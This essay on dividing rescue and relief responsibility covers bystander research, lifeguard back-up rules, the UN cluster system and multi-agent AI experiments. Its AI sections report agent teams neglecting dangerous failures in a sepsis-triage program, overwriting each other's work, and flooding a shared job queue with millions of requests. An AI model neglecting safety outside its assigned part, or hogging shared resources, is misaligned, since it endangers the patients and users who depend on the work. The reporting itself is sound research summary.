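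The story is largely false. According to the Bend Bulletin's obituary of the killer, *His killing of Genovese shocked the nation* (2016), nobody saw the whole attack, and only a few people glimpsed parts of it or recognized the cries for help. Many thought they were hearing lovers or drunks quarrel. Two people did call for help afterwards, and a 70-year-old woman went out and held Genovese until the police came. Manning, Levine and Collins, in *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping*, found no evidence in archive material that there were 38 witnesses or that the witnesses did nothing.

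The research that the story inspired has held up better. In 1968, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom from separate rooms, and one voice, a recording, seemed to have a seizure. Students who believed that more people were listening took longer to report it. Darley and Latané attributed the delay to diffusion of responsibility, meaning that each person feels less responsible when others could act. Barleben and O'Mahony report in *Bystander Effect* that a 1981 review found helping rates of about 75% for people alone and under 53% for people in groups. A 2011 meta-analysis by Fischer and colleagues, *The Bystander-Effect*, combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation, and by less in dangerous emergencies.

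A victim cares more about whether anybody helps than about how likely each person is to help. Suppose a lone bystander helps 75% of the time, while each bystander in a group of four helps only 50% of the time. If the four decide independently, at least one of them will help 94% of the time.

In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them, and each additional bystander raised the odds of somebody intervening by about 10%. On average, 16 bystanders were present and 3.76 intervened. Calming gestures counted as intervention, and some conflicts were only heated arguments, so the figures do not mean that most bystanders will risk a fight.

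Nearly four helpers may be useful for separating two angry men, but they would be too many for the water rescue in Goodin's example. Levine (2025), in *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?*, concludes from such footage that the main problem in serious emergencies is making intervention succeed, which depends on the bystanders coordinating, and that persuading them to intervene matters less. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* describes the research on how bystanders coordinate as surprisingly thin.

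These studies vary the number of bystanders, whereas Goodin worries about what happens when one of them has the job. An experiment with AI agents comes closer to testing this. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, which was fatal in the exercise if the program missed it. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping costs down, but could not do both. In some runs one agent did all the work, and in others a manager divided it among eight agents running the same model.

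With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the program's detection rate for sepsis was 59 percentage points lower when a team built it than when the model worked alone. The drop was 36 and 35 points for two other models, and 5 points or less for the remaining two. Team members were less likely to test the whole program for dangerous failures. When they found one, they often treated it as outside their task, although the same model working alone would have dealt with it.

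Telling all eight agents that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably close the gap. It closed across the models when the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements and made one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change anybody's work. Assigning responsibility can therefore excuse agents from dealing with a problem, at least if the assignments cover only the parts of a job, and the remedy in this case was to assign responsibility for the whole as well.

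Back-up always spreads responsibility in another, more formal sense. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) gives the example of two factories that both pollute a river, where the fish die only if both do it. Either factory could have prevented the deaths, so both are responsible, and the paper treats arrangements that allow this as generally undesirable. But if Ann ignores a drowning swimmer and Ben, her back-up, also does nothing, each of them could have prevented the death too. A town could avoid this only by ensuring that nobody except Ann could help, which would make swimmers less safe.

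### The charge of rule worship

Suppose Ben knows everything about the rescue, including that Ann will fail and that he would succeed. If he stays on the sand because the rescue is her job, he lets the swimmer die to comply with an arrangement that exists only to save swimmers. Philosophers call this kind of obedience "rule worship". The charge is especially awkward for Goodin, who says that Ann's special duty gets all its moral force from the general duty to save people.

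Goodin compares his view with indirect consequentialism, on which people judge an arrangement by its results but do not judge each act within it by its own results. The usual defense of not judging each act is that people in an emergency are hurried, biased and short of information. On a crowded beach somebody will nearly always think he could do better than the lifeguard, so this defense works well for ordinary bathers. It does not apply to Ben, who makes no mistakes about the facts.

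A better reply is that if everyone on the beach has unlimited knowledge, Cara and several hundred others also see Ann failing. If one replacement would save the swimmer and two would collide, they now face the same tie that Ann and Ben faced before the town had a lifeguard. Extra knowledge makes the tie harder to escape because it gives everyone the same reason to go. If Ben alone had noticed Ann failing, and knew he was the only one, he could simply go.

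The back-up therefore needs an order too. The town might name Ann first, Ben second and Cara third. They also have to know when the turn passes from one to the next. If Ben goes in whenever he privately judges that Ann is failing, he may arrive just as she recovers. Cara cannot tell whether he has noticed a problem, and may decide that he won't act. It is safer to pass the turn when something happens that everyone can observe, such as a wave for help or the beach clock reaching a fixed time.

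| What everyone can observe | Who makes the rescue | What the others do |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm sounds | Ann | Ben gets ready, and the rest stay clear |
| Ann waves for help, or is still on the sand after ten seconds | Ben | Ann leaves the rescue to him, and Cara gets ready |
| Ben waves for help, or is still on the sand ten seconds after his turn began | Cara | Ann and Ben leave the rescue to her |

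If each of the three fails independently one time in ten, all three will fail only once in a thousand emergencies. But if Ann and Ben both stay on the sand, Cara starts 20 seconds after the alarm, by which time a small child may already have gone under. A long line of reserves with a wait at each step would be little use for water rescues, though it might suit a hospital. It is also hard to choose the length of the wait when an agent is slow but still working, as members of AI teams sometimes are.

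Once it is common knowledge that Ann has failed and that Ben is next, he should take over the rescue. He had to stay out of the water because he would have got in somebody's way, but now everyone expects him to go and the others to stay. Insisting that the rescue was still Ann's would then be rule worship. Likewise, Ben should lose his place in the order if everyone on the beach can see that he has broken his leg.

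For fully informed agents, this reasoning supports more exceptions than Goodin allows. Suppose Ann is competent, but Ben is in the water a few meters from the swimmer. If it is common knowledge that he is better placed than anyone else, and that everybody will act on this, he should make the rescue even though Ann has done nothing wrong. The town could adopt the rule that the lifeguard goes unless one other person is plainly better placed. Ordinary bathers would often disagree about who that was, so Goodin's high threshold is safer for them.

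If Ben has noticed something the others have not, he can often shout it out, so that everyone has the same information before anybody moves. He has a good case for acting on private knowledge only when there is no time to shout and he has reason to think nobody else will go.

### Taking up the slack

An order of back-ups determines who acts next, but Ben may still object that he is doing Ann's work. Philosophers discuss whether people who have done their share must take up the slack that others leave.

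In *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue*, David Miller argues that when several people could make a rescue, they hold the duty collectively until they divide it fairly. They might draw straws, or one might pick up an oar and another push out the boat without a word. A bystander's first duty is to help with this coordination. Miller imagines that Alice tries to organize the people on a beach to rescue a bather and offers to go herself if they choose her, but they are too indifferent or stubborn to cooperate. He thinks she then has a strong reason, and perhaps a humanitarian duty, to rescue the bather, but does not owe the bather a rescue as a matter of justice.

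Miller treats a negligent lifeguard in the same way. You point out a bather in trouble, but the lifeguard says he will look into it after his sandwich and beer, so you swim out yourself. On Miller's view, the lifeguard broke a duty of justice, and his failure created the humanitarian duty on which you acted. You had the right to force the lifeguard to go, but he had no right to force you, and you can claim any costs from him.

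Miller applies this to five rescuers and five victims, where a fair division gives each rescuer one victim. If four of the rescuers walk away, the fifth may have a humanitarian duty to save more than one person. But he does not wrong the remaining victims if he stops after the first, because saving them was the others' job.

Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, agrees that it is unfair for the fifth rescuer to do so much, but blames the four who left rather than the principle that requires him to do more. Suppose two children are drowning and two adults could easily save one each. One adult does nothing, and the other just manages to save both children. Finley thinks the first adult has wronged the child he should have saved and the adult who had to do his share for him.

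The two philosophers disagree most clearly about who has wronged the victims. In another of Finley's cases, three children are drowning, and under a fair division one adult would save two and the other would save one. The stronger swimmer does nothing. If the weaker swimmer saves two with great effort, only the stronger has wronged the third child. But if the weaker swimmer stops after saving one, although she could have saved another, Finley holds that she has wronged both remaining children. Miller would say that she has wronged neither.

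Finley seems more convincing about the child who could still have lived, since it is hard to see why a lazy adult's presence should weaken the child's claim to a willing adult's help. Bauhn (2011) reaches a similar conclusion in *The Extension and Limits of the Duty to Rescue*. He holds that your duty to rescue is limited by how much you would have to sacrifice, not by whether your share is fair.

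A reliable back-up may also tempt the person with the first responsibility to do less. Goodin discusses well-off Swedes who know that the welfare state will feed their children if they do not. It would be absurd to conclude that they should send all their food to starving people abroad. Finley answers that "expect" can mean either "predict" or "require". You may predict that someone else will do your share, but that person can still require you to do it. This explains why shirking is wrong, though Finley does not claim that it removes the temptation.

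None of these theories determines who should attempt a rescue on a crowded beach if the lifeguard does not. Every bather who could swim out then has the same humanitarian duty. Bauhn says that a bystander has a "duty of necessity" when the people with special responsibilities fail and the rescue depends on him, but when hundreds could help, the rescue does not depend on any one of them.

Naming a second rescuer would solve this problem and part of the fairness problem. Miller allows that some groups have an understanding that each member will cover for the others. People who happen to be at the water's edge have no such understanding. But if Ben had agreed beforehand to be second, going in after Ann failed would be part of his own share, and Miller could count it as a duty of justice.

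### Lifeguard zones and a dismissal in Florida

Lifeguards already use a system of this kind, described in ISLA's training slides *Lifeguard Communications and Coverage Systems*. Each guard is responsible for one area but also watches the neighboring ones. When a guard leaves to make a rescue, those on either side cover that guard's area and help with the rescue if necessary. Guards who leave a tower report who and where they are, what is happening, how many people are involved and whether they need help, which lets the neighbors know when their back-up duty begins. The slides describe the system as highly effective but demanding in staff, planning and training.

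When the rules don't allow lifeguards to leave their zones for an emergency, a lifeguard who does so can be fired, as happened in Florida in July 2012. A beachgoer in Hallandale Beach told Tomas Lopez, a 21-year-old lifeguard, that someone was drowning about 1,500 feet away, outside the guarded area. The Christian Science Monitor's *Lifeguard fired for saving man outside his 'zone.' Outsourcing gone wrong?* reports that his employer, Jeff Ellis Management, required lifeguards to call an ambulance in such cases, and that a supervisor told him to do so. Lopez ran to the man instead. Other beachgoers were already dragging the man out when Lopez arrived, and Lopez took over and stabilized him. The company fired Lopez the same day.

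A supervisor cited liability as a reason for firing Lopez. According to CBS News' *Hallandale Beach Lifeguard Fired After Saving Man's Life*, the company also argued that he could have put the bathers in his own section at risk. His colleagues said they had covered it, but the company had not verified this. Several of them resigned in protest. Aquatics International's *Lifeguard Firing Sparks Ellis Apology, Surprise Announcement* reports that the owner apologized and offered Lopez his job back, which he declined, and that the company decided not to seek a new contract with the city.

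No guard was responsible for that stretch of water, so the drowning man was like the patient on nobody's list. A drowning adult has only a minute or so, and an ambulance was unlikely to reach him in that time. Lopez would probably have needed longer than that to run 1,500 feet over sand. The people nearby were the man's best chance of getting out, and Lopez's training was most useful once they had him on the beach.

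The company's concern for the other bathers was reasonable, but how much weight it deserves depends on whether the neighboring guards were watching Lopez's section. If they were, his absence added little risk for the bathers there. Even if they were not, a man who was certainly drowning probably mattered more than the small chance of a second emergency in the next few minutes. The greater danger was that every guard would reason as Lopez did and leave the whole beach unguarded. The company could have prevented that without banning rescues outside the zones, by naming one guard to answer calls from there and another to cover for him.

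## Lead agencies in United Nations disaster relief

International disaster relief mostly divides responsibility by kind of need, such as water, shelter or health care, rather than by place, as the lifeguard company in Florida did. Until 2005, relief organizations relied on talking to each other to divide the work for some kinds of aid. These organizations are expert and fairly well informed, and their aims overlap a good deal, but the United Nations and its partners decided that year that talking wasn't working well enough. They named a lead organization for each of these kinds of aid, an arrangement known as the cluster approach.

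### What went wrong before 2005

Jan Egeland, then the UN's Emergency Relief Coordinator, wrote in *Towards a stronger humanitarian response system* that the Indian Ocean tsunami and the crisis in Darfur had compelled him to commission an independent review. Four consultants carried out the review between February and June 2005, using questionnaires, interviews and seminars. Their report, *Humanitarian Response Review* (Adinolfi, Bassiouni and colleagues, 2005), describes several kinds of failure.

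The worst gaps affected internally displaced people, who have fled their homes but not crossed a border. Everybody looked to UNHCR, the UN's refugee agency, to help refugees, who had crossed one. For displaced people, the agencies had agreed on a "collaborative approach", which relied on goodwill and consensus. Adinolfi and colleagues found that no agency was accountable for the results. For instance, no agency was clearly responsible for camps for displaced people, and charities ended up responsible for work beyond their competence. Displaced people were in much the same position as Goodin's hospital patient on nobody's list, except that the agencies could hardly have overlooked them.

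Other failures came from poor information. Only about 60% of the organizations could account for their emergency stocks, and fewer than half had entered them in the central register. Adinolfi and colleagues thought agencies had probably moved goods unnecessarily as a result. About 60% also claimed they could provide water and sanitation in emergencies, but only about 40% took part when the need arose. Some had only one or two water tanks in stock, a shortage that better information would have exposed but not fixed.

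Water also had a traditional lead, the UN children's agency UNICEF, but many people thought it had not always done the job well, so naming a lead is not enough by itself.

The review covers gaps much more than duplication. Its nearest equivalent to Goodin's crowded beach is urban search and rescue, where so many teams arrived at disasters that their use was becoming "increasingly dysfunctional". Teams that worked under an established international coordination system generally did well.

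### One lead for each kind of aid

The Inter-Agency Standing Committee (IASC) brings together UN agencies, the Red Cross and Red Crescent, and networks of non-governmental organizations (NGOs). In September 2005 its heads agreed to appoint leads. A cluster is a group of organizations that work on one kind of aid, and its lead is responsible for organizing them. These were the first global leads, according to IASC's *Guidance Note on Using the Cluster Approach to Strengthen Humanitarian Response* (2006):

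| Kind of aid | Global lead |
|---|---|
| Health | World Health Organization |
| Nutrition | UNICEF |
| Water and sanitation | UNICEF |
| Emergency shelter | UNHCR in conflicts, the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC) in disasters |
| Running camps | UNHCR in conflicts, the International Organization for Migration (IOM) in disasters |
| Protection from violence and abuse | UNHCR |
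| Early recovery | UN Development Programme |
| Logistics | World Food Programme |
| Emergency telecommunications | UNICEF, the World Food Programme and OCHA, the UN's office for coordinating relief |

The IASC left out food, agriculture, education and refugees because it thought they already had clear leads.

Global leads set standards, train staff and build up stocks. Separate clusters in each country organize the response under a Humanitarian Coordinator, the senior UN relief official there. After a major new disaster, the coordinator should propose leads for the country, who need not be the global leads, within 24 hours if possible.

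Appointing a cluster lead mainly settles which organization should call the others together, find gaps in the relief effort and ask for volunteers to fill them. In effect, it chooses the manager in Smith's Contract Net Protocol beforehand. Unlike a lifeguard, the lead does not have to do all the work itself, and the other organizations do not have to stay out of the way. They answer to the lead only if they have agreed to. Whether a lead should be able to overrule them is a matter of jurisdiction.

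### The provider of last resort

If nobody volunteers, the lead has to act as the "provider of last resort". The original decision, quoted in IASC's *Cluster Field, Questions and Answers* (2006), attached no conditions to this duty. By November 2006 it depended on access, security and funding. The procedure was roughly as follows:

1. The lead asks the other organizations to fill the gap.
2. If they do not, the lead may have to fill it, depending on how urgent it is.
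3. If there is no money, the lead does not have to do the work but must keep trying to raise funds.
4. If fighting or a government keeps relief workers out, the lead must keep pressing for access and explain the problem.

These conditions are reasonable, since an agency cannot spend money it does not have. But they weaken the guarantee considerably, because gaps are presumably most likely in places that are dangerous, closed off or unpopular with donors.

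The IFRC refused the duty altogether. It agreed to be a "convener" for shelter after disasters, but it accepted no "open-ended or unlimited obligations" and did not become accountable to the UN.

IASC's *Operational Guidance on the Concept of 'Provider of Last Resort'*, from June 2008, requires two organizations that lead a cluster together in a country to define which of them is responsible for what. Otherwise, each could reasonably wait for the other to act.

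### Two evaluations

The IASC asked for an evaluation in two phases. *Cluster Approach Evaluation* (Stoddard, Harmer and colleagues, 2007) presents the first phase, and *Cluster Approach Evaluation 2 Synthesis Report* (Steets, Grünewald and colleagues, 2010) presents the second.

| | Stoddard and colleagues | Steets and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Countries studied in the field** | Chad, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Uganda, and Somalia (from Nairobi) | Chad, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Haiti, Myanmar, the occupied Palestinian territory, Uganda |
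| **Main evidence** | More than 400 interviews and 334 survey responses | Interviews, observation, documents and a survey, with 19 indicators for rating clusters |
| **Gaps in aid** | 68% of survey respondents thought clusters were better at filling them | Coverage improved for some needs, such as water, nutrition and child protection |
| **Last resort** | Most leads did not see its practical relevance | Leads rarely acted as one |
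| **Overall judgment** | Benefits exceeded costs | Benefits slightly exceeded costs |

Both teams found that leadership had become more predictable, but Stoddard and colleagues found no case of a poorly performing lead agency giving up its role at a Humanitarian Coordinator's request.

Neither team could compare countries that had clusters with similar countries that did not. Steets and colleagues looked for regions without clusters in the same country, but had little information about conditions before the reform. Stoddard and colleagues interviewed no recipients of aid, and many of the field staff they met had arrived too recently to remember the old system. The evaluations are therefore fairly good evidence that relief organizations found clusters useful, but weak evidence about how much better off disaster victims were.

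The direct costs were modest, at less than 1% of humanitarian aid. Global appeals raised more than $57 million between 2006 and 2008, and coordination cost several million dollars a year in each country. The time it took was harder to measure. An organization that provides water, health care and shelter might have to attend three sets of meetings, both in the capital and in the provinces. Relief workers often found the meetings inefficient, and many clusters had a full-time coordinator in the capital but none closer to the relief work, where most coordination had to happen.

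Clusters also largely excluded national and local groups. Steets and colleagues attribute this partly to setting up clusters without first finding out what already existed. In several countries, the new system weakened local organizations that had been coordinating relief. Assigning responsibility from outside can evidently disrupt an arrangement that was already working.

Dividing relief into clusters created new boundaries, and coordination between clusters was ineffective in most of the countries that Steets and colleagues studied. A cluster's definition of its task could also leave people out. After the 2005 earthquake in Pakistan, the camp cluster took responsibility only for sites with at least 50 tents and road access, which excluded survivors in smaller or more remote settlements. Dangerous failures similarly fell outside the tasks of the AI agents building a sepsis program.

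Some clusters existed formally but were barely active. Steets and colleagues visited Haiti in October and November 2009, shortly before the devastating earthquake of January 2010, and found that its agriculture and nutrition clusters met irregularly or not at all.

### Displaced people in northern Uganda

Uganda was one of the first four countries chosen for the cluster approach, and both evaluation teams went there. In the first two years of the approach, Uganda had eight clusters, one of which combined health, nutrition and HIV. UNICEF led the shelter work there, although UNHCR was the global lead for shelter in conflicts.

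The protection cluster found that organizations were running duplicate programs in one part of northern Uganda while another area lacked coverage. After discussing it, they agreed that one organization would move.

A map of who is doing what can reveal duplication like this. But if both organizations could work equally well in either area, they still face the same tie as Ann and Ben and have to decide which of them will move. Appointing a lead made it more likely that somebody would draw up such a map and bring the organizations together.

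The larger change was in UNHCR itself, which had previously worked only with refugees in Uganda but now had to protect displaced Ugandans too. People complained that it arrived late, and its own review found that the first staff were too junior and stayed too briefly. Still, UNHCR and its partners told Stoddard and colleagues that it would never have had a comparable presence without the cluster approach. In south and central Somalia, where UNHCR had not worked before, it built a network of more than 30 national partners. UNHCR presumably already knew that both countries had displaced people, but the assignment gave it a reason to treat them as its own responsibility.

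By September 2009, Uganda's early recovery cluster was meeting irregularly or not at all, and relief workers disputed whether the Karamoja region should have clusters. Part of the difficulty there was political pressure not to call the situation humanitarian.

### What information could have fixed

Several of these failures would have survived even if every agency had known all the facts about needs and supplies:

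| Failure | Would full information have cured it? | What else was necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies moved goods unnecessarily | Mostly | Very little |
| Organizations in Uganda duplicated programs | In part | A way to decide which one would move |
| No agency was accountable for displaced people | No | A named lead with staff and money |
| Pakistan's camp cluster left out small settlements | No | Somebody responsible for people outside the definition |
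| Gaps persisted because donors did not pay | Probably not | Money |

The strongest evidence for naming a lead agency comes from aid to internally displaced people. Agencies knew about them and had agreed to share the work, yet serious gaps remained. Refugees had similar needs but a recognized lead agency, and there was much less confusion about who should help them. The comparison isn't perfect, because that agency also had its own budget and legal mandate.

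The effects of the cluster approach are hard to separate from the effects of funding. The first global appeal raised $25 million of the $38.6 million requested, and some leads expanded their staff when they took on the role. Improvements in those sectors may have come as much from the extra capacity as from the assignment of responsibility. Similarly, a lead's failure to fill a gap that nobody would fund is not good evidence against having leads.

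Relief organizations depend on voluntary contributions and often compete for them, which further complicates coordination. Steets and colleagues found that when clusters helped decide who got money, members came into conflict and traded support for each other's proposals, while lead agencies had conflicts of interest. Even if agencies knew exactly where a program was most useful, each might still want to run it. In October 2005, a writer in *Talk Back*, the newsletter of the NGO network ICVA, asked whether clusters were just a "band-aid" on deeper problems in the system.

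Some of the need for lead agencies came from organizations having different mandates and budgets, so disaster relief cannot isolate the effect of interference among helpers who want the same outcome. But the duplication in Uganda shows how a coordination problem can remain after the facts are known. The neglect of displaced people shows that experts can agree to share a responsibility without making sure that anyone carries it out.

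### Refugees and displaced people in the same town

UNHCR coordinates aid to refugees under its own mandate rather than through clusters. (Palestinian refugees in the Near East have a separate UN agency.) This division becomes unclear when refugees and internally displaced people live in the same places, as they often do.

Suppose a town shelters both refugees and internally displaced people, who share a well. When the pump breaks, UNHCR is responsible for supplying the refugees and the water cluster for supplying the displaced people. Both may send an engineer, or each may leave the repair to the other. Counting the families or testing the water will not determine who should repair the pump, because both assignments are valid. UNHCR's responsibility is defined by who needs help and the water cluster's by what kind of help they need, so the well falls under both.

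UNHCR and OCHA agreed on a joint note about such mixed situations in 2014. More than a decade later, Chaiban and Waaijman (2025), in *The humanitarian Reset*, still found "fragmentation and confusion" between the two systems. They recommended using clusters where appropriate, with a refugee expert alongside them, and making joint plans and funding appeals. ICVA likewise observes that cluster coordination often overlaps with UNHCR's. A joint plan would solve the problem of the well if it assigned the repair to either UNHCR or the water cluster, and which one it chose would matter much less than that it chose one.

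### The humanitarian reset

Chaiban and Waaijman wrote their proposal for a wider reform called the humanitarian reset. The Global Protection Cluster reports that Tom Fletcher, the Emergency Relief Coordinator, launched the reset in a letter of March 10, 2025. A sudden loss of money made the reform more urgent. According to the Humanitarian Advisory Group (2025), the United States ended humanitarian assistance that January, and Britain and Germany also cut their aid budgets.

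Lack of money was not the only reason. Chaiban and Waaijman, who chaired an IASC policy group, described the cluster system as too bureaucratic, too centralized in capitals and too dominated by the UN. By then it had 11 clusters and four specialized groups within protection. They proposed to reduce these to eight clusters altogether:

- Shelter, camp management, and housing and land rights would become one cluster, because a well-run camp needs adequate shelter.
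- The protection cluster would absorb its groups for child protection, gender-based violence and mine action.
- Logistics and telecommunications would form one service cluster.
- Early recovery would stop being a cluster and become a link with longer-term development work.

They decided against merging health with nutrition, or shelter with water, because the organizations have different expertise. This is a sensible way to limit the problems that division causes. A merger can remove a boundary where things get lost, but it can also weaken the specialization that made the division useful. Chaiban and Waaijman themselves list loss of expertise as a risk.

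Shelter officials already had some experience of merging. *SAG meeting* (2025) shows that in August 2025, 17 of 43 countries had separate groups for shelter, camps, and housing and land, while six had merged clusters. The new global cluster is called Shelter, Land and Site Coordination (*SAG Meeting Notes*, 2025). IOM and the IFRC became its joint leads in February 2026 (IFRC, 2026). Because the IFRC had earlier refused to be a provider of last resort, the two particularly need to settle who has that duty.

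The Global Protection Cluster reports that the heads of the IASC organizations have also formally approved the consolidation of protection. The logistics and telecommunications coordinators held workshops in December to prepare for the merger of their clusters, which the telecommunications cluster (ETC) scheduled for 2026.

The reset also aims to give local organizations more power. Chaiban and Waaijman recommended that these organizations help lead coordination from the start of a response wherever feasible, with funding. A related proposal, *Humanitarian Reset Empowering Humanitarian Leadership* (2025), would have Humanitarian Coordinators request clusters only as needed, to "complement, not overtake" local structures. These recommendations address the exclusion that Steets and colleagues found in 2010. Membership has broadened since then, and local and national organizations make up an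 average of 50–60% of members, according to notes from the Global Shelter Cluster, but joining a cluster does not give an organization much say in running it.

Humanitarian Action's *Humanitarian Needs and Response Plan Afghanistan 2026* describes an example of simplification. Single teams that include both relief organizations and those working on basic needs are replacing two overlapping sets of regional groups. Relief organizations are keeping separate teams in the provinces, however, so that they can respond quickly to sudden emergencies.

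## Teams of AI agents with and without assigned tasks

Relief organizations have separate mandates and budgets, so it is hard to tell how many of their problems come from interfering with each other's work. Teams of AI agents allow a cleaner test because researchers can give several copies of one model the same goal and let them exchange unlimited messages. Researchers can then compare a preassigned team, in which each agent has its tasks before work begins, with a self-organizing team, whose members choose their own tasks.

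### Twenty short functions

In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with teams of one to five agents. All agents in a team ran the same model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. Each job had twenty subtasks, each of which was to write one short function (a small piece of a program) in its own file. Together the functions made up a library of mathematical tools, an analysis of sales data or a program for drawing graphics.

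The researchers varied how much the subtasks depended on each other. In the most parallel version, agents could write 18 of the functions in any order. In the mixed version, 10 functions formed a chain, each depending on the one before, and in the serial version the chain had 16.

For the preassigned teams, a program divided the subtasks in advance and gave any long chain to a single agent. At the start of each round, every agent in the self-organizing teams received a list showing the status and owner of all twenty subtasks. The agents then replied simultaneously and could use their replies to claim a subtask, edit a file, run the tests or write to each other.

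| Median | Preassigned teams | Self-organizing teams |
|---|---|---|
| **Speed compared with one agent** | 1.36 times as fast | 0.88 times as fast |
| **Failed tests during the job** | 4 | 19 |
| **Extra time the slowest agent took in a round** | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

The typical self-organizing team was therefore slower than a single agent, and it also used more computing. As these teams grew, they processed more tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) without getting faster.

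Some of the disappointing speed comes from the work itself. According to Amdahl's law, if a share *p* of a job can run in parallel, *n* agents can speed it up by at most 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*). For five agents, this limit is about 3.6 when *p* is 0.9, 1.7 when *p* is 0.5, and 1.2 when *p* is 0.2. Both kinds of team did the same jobs and so had the same limits, which means the law cannot explain the difference in speed between the teams.

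Mieczkowski and colleagues trace much of the difference to interference, which took three forms in the self-organizing teams:

- Two agents edited the same file in the same round, and one silently overwrote the other's work.
- An agent replaced a file that a teammate had written in an earlier round.
- An agent started on a function before anyone had written the function it relied on.

The self-organizing teams also had more idle rounds, in which an agent sent messages but finished nothing. Some agents were trying to do a subtask that another agent had blocked, and others were discussing what to do next. In one team of four, an agent called Dev3 reported for thirteen rounds in a row that it was still blocked on task 5, although the message listed Dev3 as that task's owner.

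The closest match to Goodin's beach occurred in the first round of a job shared by three copies of Gemini 3 Flash. All three claimed the first subtask, a function for formatting numbers, and they wrote it differently, with one rounding to two decimal places and another to three. The list correctly showed that nobody had claimed the subtask yet, but none of the copies could know that the other two were about to claim it. They all made the obvious choice, like the copies that reached for the same colored ball.

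Preassigned teams did worse at handling slow agents. Teammates could not take over a slow agent's work, so they waited longer for it. In one Gemini job, an agent that had run out of work kept offering to take over some of a teammate's subtasks, then congratulated the teammate on finishing them. In that job, 45% of the replies achieved nothing. A rule that released unfinished subtasks to idle agents would presumably recover some of this time without letting every agent choose freely from the start.

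The medians probably make the self-organizing teams look better than they were. When a team ran out of rounds before finishing, the researchers discarded the attempt and ran it again, which happened 91 times, always with self-organizing teams. On the other hand, the experiment suited preassignment unusually well. The subtasks were small, the instructions specified each one exactly, and the program that assigned them had information in advance about which functions relied on which. The manager of a real project seldom has that much information. The count of failed tests also includes mistakes made during the work, many of which the agents may have corrected before they finished.

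### Peers with a shared forum

Whether a team beats a single agent depends heavily on the kind of work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), by Yubin Kim and colleagues, compared 180 configurations with matched budgets, covering five ways of organizing agents and four sets of tasks. Extra agents helped only when the task split into fairly separate parts, and they could seriously hurt performance on sequential tasks that required a lot of tool use. A formula based on the task, the model and the team's organization accounted for about half of the variation in performance.

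Searching software for security flaws is easy to divide among agents, and self-organizing agents do well at it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 45 agents with identical prompts that looked for flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and they all shared a forum. They reviewed each other's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided which findings counted. Anthropic compared them with agents that each worked alone on an assigned section of code.

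With the model Mythos Preview, the 45 agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about 9.9 per million, while the agents working alone found 21 using 6.5 million, or about 3.2 per million. The agents working alone had been told to look in the central parts of the projects, and roughly half of the 266 flaws were outside those parts. Within them, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. The two methods found mostly different flaws, with only 12 in common.

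Two agents can search the same file without damaging each other's work, so a bad division of work at worst wastes effort. Letting agents choose their own work also helped, because they went where flaws seemed easiest to find, built their own tools and specialized in particular kinds of flaw. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of assignment, because the solitary agents also lacked a forum.

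Anthropic also had swarms of up to 80 agents spend 12 hours building an online fantasy game, a job with interdependent parts. Some swarms were told only to form teams and work together. Others received a list of teams to form, such as programmers, artists and play testers. In a third version, one agent was the CEO and the rest had to take assignments from it.

The prompts made little difference. All the games were bad, with baffling controls and a pace no human player could follow. This is some evidence against the idea that naming a boss is enough to coordinate a team, and it fits the earlier finding that the titles Leader and Follower did not help two agents clear a table of balls. But because every version failed at the main task, it is hard to tell which way of organizing the work was better.

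The choice of model mattered more. Agents proposed changes to the shared program, and a proposal counted only when an agent merged it into the main version. In swarms of 80, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 made 876 and 980 proposals, respectively, but merged few because the changes conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, mainly by avoiding each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files extensively and merged most of its changes.

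When each agent works only on its own files, the team has in effect assigned responsibility by file, even though nobody allocated the files. This keeps agents from overwriting each other's work, but if they hardly work together, the parts of the game may not fit together well.

Agents with the same model and similar instructions also tend to have the same idea at the same time. In an early version of the game experiment, all the agents started at once, and 18 out of 30 gave their working copy of the program the same name, "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked the agents in a swarm to create impressive things individually, more than half built either a compiler or a program for rendering light, although they could have checked with each other first.

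In another test, agents had to submit jobs through a queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with automatic requests, as often as 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and had 117 jobs accepted. Each agent had its own jobs to get through, so this was partly competition. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents can agree on common rules, but how well they would use it depends on their instructions and on the model.

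### Turning textbooks into checked proofs

The largest teams have worked on formalization, which means rewriting mathematics in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. A formalization project has thousands of parts that agents can work on at once, but a theorem from one part is of little use in the others unless the agents define shared terms in compatible ways.

Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026) report in *Automatic Textbook Formalization* that about 30,000 short-lived agents running Claude Opus 4.5 formalized a graduate textbook of more than 500 pages in a week. They proved all 340 target theorems and definitions, at an estimated cost of $100,000. Some agents translated a chapter's definitions and theorem statements into Lean, and others each received one theorem to prove. Reviewers checked every proposed change. Agents could also report problems in a shared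 list, and maintainer agents received these as tasks.

Every agent therefore had an assignment, but some responsibilities were still assigned to no one. Agents working on three chapters each wrote their own definition of the same object, a type of partition. All three definitions were correct and equivalent. When agents noticed, they wrote a common definition, which two of the chapters adopted. The third already had 8,000 lines that relied on its own definition, so the agents kept that definition and proved it equivalent to the common one.

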